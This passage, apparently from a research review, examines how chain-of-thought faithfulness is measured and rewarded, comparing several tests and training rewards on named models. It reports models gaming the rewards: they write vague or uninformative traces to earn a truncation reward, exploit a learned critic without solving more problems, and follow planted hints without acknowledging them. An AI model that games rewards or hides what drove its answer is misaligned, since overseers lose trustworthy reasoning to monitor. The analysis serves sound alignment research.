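Faithfulness fell by 13.7 percentage points in MiMo and 10.5 in Olmo when RLVR followed fine-tuning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning rewards a coherent trace directly, while RLVR rewards only the format and the correct answer. But applying RLVR directly to the MiMo base model lowered the score by just 0.6 points. If the reward alone were responsible, that drop should have been larger.

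The definition of causal influence creates a more serious problem. In one example, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model normally answers that the shortest distance in a geometry problem is 4. When given planted reasoning that arrives at 16, the model points out that the question asks for the distance, not its square, and returns to 4. Its trace and answer now support the same option as before, so $\kappa$ is 0. The response is therefore unfaithful by the published formula, even though the model found and explained the mistake in the planted reasoning.

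A model that gets better at catching errors can therefore get a lower faithfulness score. This may well have happened with MiMo. In the version with both stages of training, 69% of the failures involve no change in position, compared with only 38% in the version with RLVR alone. The scores for different tasks are also consistent with this explanation. They are lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a capable model can check a calculation and recover, and in both subjects more than half of the failures involve no change in position.

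Some of these recoveries were surely silent. The paper attributes the low scores in mathematics and code to silent corrections, which are a real problem for anyone reading the trace. The language model that graded the responses also recorded whether each one identified the planted flaw, so sorting the unchanged answers by that label would show how much of the drop after RLVR came from open corrections.

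A high faithfulness score isn't always a good sign either. On logic questions, Qwen3-32B normally wrote an average of 1,608 tokens, but only 47 after the planted reasoning. Its faithfulness score was 88.6%. In most cases it must have accepted the flawed argument and stopped thinking. This is strong evidence that the text in its trace can determine its answer, but not that the model reasons well.

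The result can also depend on whether a model treats the planted text as its own. The experimenters couldn't insert text into the private trace of closed models, so they put it in an earlier turn and asked the model to continue. On the mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often described the planted text as someone else's reasoning and criticised it, a sensible response that the test counted as inconsistent.

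### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, come to the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including film-review sentiment, GSM8K and medical exam questions. A model first writes out its reasoning. In a new prompt, the experimenters then give it the original question and the reasoning with one sentence missing, and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. In a second test they show the model only one sentence, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer this way. Their overall score is

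$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is highest when every sentence matters and none is enough alone. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest scores, with a necessity of 74% to 88% on five tasks and 24% on the medical questions. The table shows necessity for some of the models.

| Model | Group in the paper | Sentiment | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3% | 87.5% |
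| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | RL-trained | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking, not RL-trained | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinking, not RL-trained | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that training with reinforcement learning, rather than merely producing thinking tokens, makes models use their reasoning. This conclusion depends on correctly identifying which models were trained that way. They acknowledge that xAI had not disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified the model by its behaviour. They put Grok-4 in the group without reinforcement learning because its reasoning seemed unused, then cited it as evidence that models in that group don't use their reasoning, which is circular. If xAI did use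 reinforcement learning for the reasoning mode, Grok-4 is a counterexample.

The two DeepSeek models in the RL-trained group are distilled, like the one Jia and Mu tested, so o4-mini is the only model in the group that itself went through reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, Nemotron-Ultra had slightly higher necessity than o4-mini, even though the paper puts it in the group without RL training.

There is also good reason to doubt the figures for o4-mini. The sentiment task has only two answers, and the prompt always includes the whole review. Yet when given one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini reportedly repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would have repeated it about half the time. Shuffling the sentences reportedly changed its answer in 91% of tests. A strong model is unlikely to reverse its judgment of a film review that often because its reasoning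 was reordered. More likely, many of its replies were empty or unreadable and the program counted them as changed answers, which would both raise necessity and lower sufficiency.

Other results in the paper look similar. When Kimi-K2.5 had to answer the sentiment task without reasoning, it scored 0% to 3%, again far below chance. On a news-classification task, Claude Opus at first had a necessity of 73% because of an error in the program that read the answers. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the error, the figure was 3.5%.

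Even if the test had extracted every answer correctly, it would not have examined the reasoning that RLVR trained. OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, so the deleted sentences came from the explanation in its visible response.

Low necessity is also difficult to interpret, because a new prompt lets the model solve the problem again. Writing out its reasoning improved DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, so it can't have been right more than 45% of the time without reasoning. But when the experimenters showed it a single sentence from its solution, it gave the original answer 93% of the time, probably because it had redone the calculation. To reduce this problem, Jia and Mu had the model continue its own trace instead of prompting it again.

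Redundancy can also make a useful sentence appear unnecessary. If one line is "5 + 3 = 8" and the next is "8 apples at 2 dollars each cost 16 dollars", deleting the first line loses nothing. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment. In their account, a model with $k$ independent routes to the answer has a necessity of at most $1/k$, so 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies that there are at most 1,000 routes, and it sets no minimum. Two independent routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because whichever sentence the experimenter deletes, one route is still complete.

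Their most convincing experiment uses invented film reviews. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a sentence of reasoning changed the answers of Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B 3% to 18% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", it changed them 28% to 35% of the time. This again suggests that models depend more on their written reasoning when the answer is less obvious.

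### Reordering the steps

Adding an error or deleting a sentence changes the information available to the model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Yu and colleagues who studied outcome rewards, argue in *CRoS* that a changed answer might therefore show only that the model responds to information, not that it follows the reasoning. Their test keeps every step and changes only the order.

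They treat each line of the trace as a step and shuffle the lines. To make sure that the order really changes, they use Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{t(t-1)/2}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order, and $D$ is the number that have swapped. The value is 1 for the original order and −1 for the reverse. They look for shuffles with a $\tau$ of 0.3 or less. With four steps, the order 2, 1, 3, 4 has one swapped pair out of six, so $\tau$ is 0.67 and they would reject it. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 has three swapped pairs, so $\tau$ is 0 and they would accept it.

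For a trace $z$ with shuffled versions $\tilde{z}_1, \dots, \tilde{z}_M$, the score is

$$F = \ell(z) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{z}_j)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's original answer, given the question and that version of the trace. They use two shuffles per trace. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after the original trace and 0.4 and 0.2 after the shuffled ones, $F$ is −0.22 − (−1.26) = 1.04. If shuffling makes no difference, $F$ is 0.

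To compare this measure with older ones, the CRoS team inserted one sentence revealing the answer into traces, without changing the original steps. They then moved the sentence to different positions. In their view, a good measure of causal use should hardly change.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| CRoS | 0.07 | 0.12 |

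The early-answering result shows that the position of one sentence can make the same derivation look either mostly unused or mostly necessary. The test is still working as intended, because it measures when the answer becomes available, and a sentence that gives the answer away near the start makes it available sooner.

The comparison is also more favorable to CRoS than it looks. CRoS had the narrowest range, but its scores were much lower to begin with. Its highest score was about 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes and 2.7 times for early answering. Its scores were low because shuffling moves the revealing sentence but never removes it, so the answer stays probable in any order.

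Order matters more in some reasoning traces than in others. Shuffling may make a chain of equations hard to follow, but three independent subtotals give the same sum in any order. A list of subtotals would therefore score low on a shuffling test even if the model couldn't answer without it. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, shuffling changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to GSM8K problems only 2.7% of the time, although writing out the reasoning had greatly improved its accuracy. A high score is also ambiguous, because shuffled text, like a trace cut off early, may simply confuse the model.

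The most important limitation of CRoS for studying RLVR is that the model doing the scoring is not the one being trained. Yu and colleagues developed CRoS as a training reward, and they calculate $\ell$ with a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning begins. The model in training writes the trace and the answer, and the score measures how much the order of the steps matters to the frozen copy. Suppose the trained model learns to recognise the answer immediately but still writes a careful derivation. The frozen copy may need that derivation in the right order, so the score will be high even though the trained model no longer uses it. CRoS therefore measures whether a trace would guide the original model to the answer. To find out whether the trained model uses its own trace, the researchers would have to calculate the same score with the trained model.

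### Why the studies disagree about reinforcement learning

RFEval reports that RLVR after fine-tuning makes models less faithful, while Basu and Chakraborty report that reinforcement learning is what makes reasoning matter. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests having different criteria for whether a model uses its trace.

Suppose RLVR teaches a model to check each step and repair any errors. When an experimenter adds a mistake, the model returns to its original answer more often than before, so it appears less dependent on its trace in the adding-mistakes test and gets a lower faithfulness score under RFEval's formula. If the experimenter deletes a sentence, the model fills the gap, and the step appears unnecessary. Jia and Mu's labels would record more self-correction, but only if the model mentioned the error. A reader who relies on the trace would probably prefer this model to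 one that follows every mistake, but most of the tests would rank it lower.

A model that has instead learned to answer directly from the question will also keep its answer when mistakes are added to the trace or sentences are removed. Low sensitivity after RLVR is therefore weak evidence of detachment unless the experimenters also show that the model would give the same answer without any trace, or that it didn't react to the error at all.

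The choice of models matters as much as the choice of test. Basu and Chakraborty compare finished models from different companies, which differ in size, data and much else besides reinforcement learning. Jia and Mu compare a distilled model with two ordinary ones. RFEval compares training stages within a model family, and Fu and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-3B before and after GRPO. Both are much closer to a test of RLVR.

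Those two studies are mostly consistent. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO made answers depend more on the reasoning when it started from the base model, but not when it started from the instruction-tuned one. In RFEval, RLVR made almost no difference to the MiMo base model and lowered the scores of the fine-tuned ones. Both results suggest that the effect of RLVR depends on what the model had already learned. However, RFEval used publicly released models whose developers changed both the training data and the training method between stages, so the drop can't be attributed to the answer-only reward alone.

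## Whether reasoning can be rewarded for affecting the answer

When a model's answers don't depend on its written reasoning, either the task doesn't call for such reasoning or the training failed to teach the model to use it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the task and changing the training. If the change makes answers depend on the reasoning without lowering accuracy, the task wasn't the cause.

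### Worked solutions before reinforcement learning

The cleanest experiment of this kind changes the model's starting point and keeps the reward the same. In their study of outcome rewards, Yu and colleagues took the eight puzzles on which Qwen2.5-3B had made almost no use of its reasoning traces and fine-tuned the model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 worked solutions before the usual answer-only training.

The table gives end-of-training scores for causal importance (CIR, the truncation score) and sufficiency (SR, whether a separate reader can recover the answer).

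| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

The reward was the same in every row, so it can't alone explain why the traces went unused.

Two or eight examples are too few to teach a model eight kinds of puzzle, so they more likely taught it to write down each intermediate matrix or number instead of describing what it will do. The larger sets raised both accuracy and the reasoning's causal effect on the answer.

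### Adding the measurement to the reward

Worked solutions aren't always available, so Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding the two properties directly. They added one score or the other to the ordinary reward $r$:

$$R = r + \alpha \, \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = r + \beta \, \text{CIR}$$

To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in each trace instead of after every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Both scores rose, training on one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward at a weight of 0.8 also eventually matched the accuracy of answer-only training, although the answer-only model learned faster at first.

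The model could therefore reach the same accuracy whether or not its reasoning traces affected the answer. This suggests that the answer-only reward allowed the traces to separate from the answer but didn't favour that separation. But the model couldn't learn a method it lacked from the added rewards. When it started with almost no correct answers, they didn't reliably improve accuracy, whereas worked solutions could.

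A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, since the reader could then solve the puzzle itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter score, computed after also removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A language model also judged that the new traces more often contained concrete steps and calculations.

Concrete steps can still be wrong, and the published examples are mixed. Before the change, the model named the operations for rotating a matrix, and afterwards it wrote out the matrix and rotated it correctly. But when asked how many 1s are in the binary form of 102202527, a model trained with one of the added rewards wrote a binary string with eight 1s and answered sixteen. The correct count is 17, so its answer was closer than the count in its written string. When asked for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate,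 the CIR-trained model wrote two lists of arbitrary-looking numbers and answered 557.

The formulas allow this. When $\alpha$ is 1, a wrong answer with a clear trace scores 0 + 1, the same as a right answer with a vague trace. A truncation score rewards a trace when the answer can be predicted from its first half, but nobody could predict 557 from the first half of its trace.

### Earning a truncation reward by withholding information

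Yu and colleagues, who developed the CRoS shuffling test, found that this weakness can do serious harm. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, on two kinds of puzzle, using each measure of causal use in turn as an extra reward that only correct responses could earn. One kind of puzzle is about relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues, and the other is a number grid with given row and column sums. They tested the model on five other kinds of logic and game puzzle on which reasoning improves accuracy.

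| Extra reward | Accuracy, trained puzzles | Accuracy, unseen puzzles | Average trace, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer-only) | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 |
| Early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% | 350 |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 |
| Adding mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 754 |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | not reported |
| CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 |

With the CIR reward, 30% of traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. A judge model rated 31% of the steps in the CIR traces as informative, compared with 52% after answer-only training.

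A truncation reward is higher the more a model's final answer differs from the answer it would give if its reasoning were cut off partway through. A trace that records each result as it goes makes the final answer probable early, so cutting off the rest changes little and the reward is low. If the trace is instead a few empty remarks followed by the answer, the model has to guess when cut off before the answer, so the reward is higher.

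A reward for CIR can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time after informative traces, which have a CIR of 0.3, and 45% of the time after vague ones, which have a CIR of 0.6. If each correct response receives a reward of 1 plus its CIR, the average reward is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 for informative traces and 0.45 × 1.6 = 0.72 for vague ones. If CIR is instead multiplied by 0.3 before it is added, the averages are 0.545 and 0.531, so informative traces receive the higher reward.

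The reward's weight and scaling mattered in practice. The CRoS team gave the older measures a weight of 1, following the earlier study, but gave their own a weight of 0.3 and converted its scores to ranks. When they made the same changes to CIR, its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from the reward's weight and scaling rather than from truncation itself. But when they trained on the number grids alone, even the original CIR reward beat answer-only training, by 43.4% to 39.2%.

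The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The first mainly tested models on the same kinds of puzzle they were trained on. In that setting, the CIR reward lowered the Gemma model's score by only two points, and the large drop came on new kinds of puzzle. The first study also began with traces that had almost no useful content to lose, while the Gemma model wrote long traces before training.

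Adding SR to CIR corrects some of the damage. The average trace grew from 316 tokens to 1,376, and accuracy on unseen puzzles rose to 38.2%. The two rewards conflict when a trace leaves out the answer, because a reader can't recover the answer from it.

### Discouraging self-correction

The reward for sensitivity to errors has a different side effect. It gives a higher score to a model that accepts errors than to one that catches them, even when both answered the original question correctly. An untrained copy of Gemma inserts a wrong conclusion at five points in the trace, and each time the model in training continues from there. The score is the share of continuations that end in a different answer, so a model that catches four of the five errors scores 0.2, while one that accepts all five scores 1.

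After this training, 12% of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after answer-only training. Part of the difference may be due to shorter traces, which have fewer places for such words. The evidence is clearer in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. There, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

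Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose slightly at the default difficulty, but at the hardest setting it fell from 18.8% to 15.2%. On a test with five times as many questions, the model scored lower at both settings. Checking one's work should matter most on hard problems, so this pattern fits the CRoS team's explanation.

### Rewarding the order of the steps

CRoS avoids both incentives by keeping all of the trace's content and shuffling its lines. The training program ranks the correct responses to a question by how much shuffling lowers the answer's probability, then adds

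$$R_{\text{CRoS}} = 0.3 \left( \frac{2(\text{rank} - 1)}{n - 1} - 1 \right)$$

where $n$ is the number of correct responses and the highest rank goes to the largest drop. Three correct responses would get −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The ranking is essential. With raw scores and a weight of 1, average accuracy over five difficulty levels was 34.5%, below the 38.0% from answer-only training.

The headline gain of five points (46.8% against 41.8%) comes from 500 questions. If the two models' errors are independent, that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error. On 2,500 questions, it shrank to 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%). The advantage also appeared with a 12-billion-parameter model (58.4% against 56.4%) and with other training puzzles, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the first result suggests. The share of problems with at least one response correct in both reasoning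 and answer, averaged across different numbers of attempts, was 43.4%, two points higher than with answer-only training.

The CRoS team also tested whether the model admits to using hints. They took questions the model could answer correctly and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The trace did so in 34.0% of these cases after CRoS, compared with 18.8% after answer-only training and 20.2% before training. Under a stricter count that required the trace to mention the hint's source, the rates were 26.0% after CRoS and 13.3% after answer-only training.

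One question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and includes an incorrect hint, 0.24609375. The model trained on inserted mistakes wrote the false equation 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 = 0.24609375. The CRoS model correctly calculated 0.234375 and wrote that the metadata suggested another value, but still gave the hinted answer. Its reasoning would show a reader what had happened, though its answer was as wrong as the other model's.

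CRoS also made the model follow hints more often. Its sycophancy score, which measures how readily a model adopts the answer a hint suggests, was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after answer-only training and 0.106 before training. If this score is the share of questions on which the model adopted the hinted answer, the model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of questions after CRoS, 11% after answer-only training and 8% before training. After CRoS, the model would then acknowledge a larger share of the hints it followed but still mislead readers on more questions.

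Refusals were also less common than after answer-only training. The refusal rate fell from 68.7% to 64.9% on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, and from 7.6% to 4.0% on the Impossible Test, which consists of unsolvable problems. The CRoS team suggest that a model which relies more on its trace is more likely to carry an answer from the trace into its response, even when it should have declined. If so, this drawback comes from the model's reliance on its trace.

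None of these results establishes that the trained model depended more on its own reasoning traces. A higher CRoS reward can't establish this either, because that reward comes from a frozen copy of the original model.

### Asking other models to finish the reasoning

A trace might be more useful if other models had to work from it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, describe a method named REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a trace, and a program cuts it at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models each continue from every cut. The speaker earns one point for each of the nine continuations that reaches its own answer, right or wrong:

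$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

where $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer after cut $j$.

REMUL is close to the opposite of a truncation reward. It rewards the speaker for making its conclusion clear early, whereas CIR rewards keeping the conclusion uncertain until late. REMUL also has a loophole, because the listeners are given the question too. If they can all answer it unaided, even an empty trace earns nine points.

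Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested it on four other benchmarks. The table shows averages across the four. In the last two columns, higher scores mean the answers depended more on the trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
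| Reward for listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Answer-only training made this larger model more accurate and less dependent on its traces, which supports the critics, though both changes were small. Training on the sum of the two rewards gave worse results than no training on both accuracy and hints. During that run, listener agreement improved slowly and correctness stalled. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, but the weights may be partly responsible, because their formula gave three points for a correct answer and nine for full agreement. The model could therefore gain more reward by making its answers predictable than by getting them right.

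They solved this by training the model in two separate stages. They first used reinforcement learning with the agreement reward alone, then fine-tuned the model on correct answers while leaving the trace out of the loss. Critics blame this second kind of training, directly on the reference answer, for detachment. It slightly lowered both measures of causal use, but they stayed above their original levels. With these amounts of training, a model can therefore learn the answers directly and still keep most of its dependence on the trace.

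In the last row of the table, rewarding the model for citing hints made it cite them far more often, but its answers depended less on its written reasoning. This matters for interpreting CRoS because citing hints and using the written reasoning are separate behaviors, and a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

### Learning what good reasoning looks like

Experts' traces can also train a critic that scores reasoning directly. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that each token belongs to good reasoning. The good examples were expert traces and any of the model's own traces that reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were traces that reached another answer and expert traces with planted errors, such as a plus sign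 turned into a minus. Each token's reward is

$$v = \log \frac{D}{1 - D}$$

which is 0 when the critic is undecided, +2.2 at a probability of 0.9 and −2.2 at 0.1.

The critic can find mistakes that an answer-only reward can't penalise. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct solutions to school maths problems and left the final answer unchanged. In the best case, the steepest fall in the critic's reward came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, about 30 points above chance. However, the critic was trained on the same sort of planted error.

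The critic worked best as a training signal when it scored only the last token of the trace. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 85.8% of the maths problems, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning on the expert traces. When the critic scored every token, the model solved only 38.4%, because the critic's mistakes accumulated and the model learned to get higher scores from the critic without solving more problems. An ordinary answer-only reward reached 89.0% and also beat every version of the critic on the other eight combinations of model and benchmark.

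Fanconi and colleagues present this as a method for cases where no program can check answers, but it still compares the model's answers with the expert's, which is a reference check. When they removed that comparison, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, which means much of the useful signal came from the final answer. The critic also judges whether a trace is good, not whether the model relied on it, so a model that could already answer correctly without the reasoning could still score well with a correct but unnecessary derivation.

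### Subtracting what the model could do without reasoning

Reference-likelihood rewards can show more directly whether a trace helped, by comparing the reference answer's probability with and without it. If the trace doesn't raise that probability, the reward can be zero.

*RLP* (2025) applies this idea during pretraining, where the "answer" is simply the next token of ordinary text. The model writes a short thought $z$ before predicting token $x_t$, and earns

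$$R = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \bar{\pi}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is a baseline that predicts without a thought. Raising a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.92. The update treats this reward as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate through it. That removes the answer term, the part of the log-probability reward's gradient that trains directly on the reference.

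RLPR, the method that averages token probabilities, also treats its reward as a number. Among responses to the same question, subtracting the reference answer's score without reasoning matters only because negative results are clipped to zero. Suppose the reference scores 0.6 without reasoning, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 after four traces. The rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. An empty trace would also earn 0, so a model whose reasoning lowers the score gains nothing by dropping it. This might prevent the collapse that occurred on theorem proofs, but the reward also doesn't distinguish a trace that lowers the score slightly from one that lowers it a lot.

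Yu and colleagues report that the subtraction made training more stable. Qwen2.5-7B trained with their method, RLPR, averaged 53.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when trained with a rule-based checker. These accuracy scores don't show whether the trained model's answers depended on its reasoning traces.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to creative writing, with a human-quality reference text in place of a single right answer. It computes the reference's log-probability before any reasoning and again after each step. A step counts as productive if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and raises the log-probability by any amount. The model's score for $c$ productive steps is $\tanh(c/2)$, which is 0.46 for one step, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four. This score makes up 70% of the reward. The rest depends on how the response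 ranks within its group by the reference's probability after both the trace and the model's own text.

Although OPERA starts from the no-reasoning baseline, it doesn't subtract that baseline from the result of the whole trace. It counts only the rises in the reference answer's log-probability. If the log-probability goes from −10 to −12, then −11, −13 and −12, and both rises come at a "wait", the model receives a reward of 0.76 even though its reasoning left the reference answer less likely than before. Only the ranking works against rewarding such reasoning.

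Jiang and colleagues intervened on reasoning traces in the original Qwen3-8B, before OPERA training. When they replaced its reasoning with a stronger model's, its creative writing score rose from 25.7 to as much as 31.8, so its traces already affected its writing. After training, scores improved on all four writing benchmarks, but those gains don't show whether the traces' influence had grown.

Even an exact subtraction would reward some traces that contain no reasoning. Suppose a model guesses 10 and opens its trace with "The answer is 10". If 10 is the reference answer, the line sharply raises its probability, and the trace gets nearly the maximum reward. Removing the line would lower that probability, so the answer does depend on the trace, but the line only records a guess. A trace that derives 10 over twenty lines would get about the same reward.
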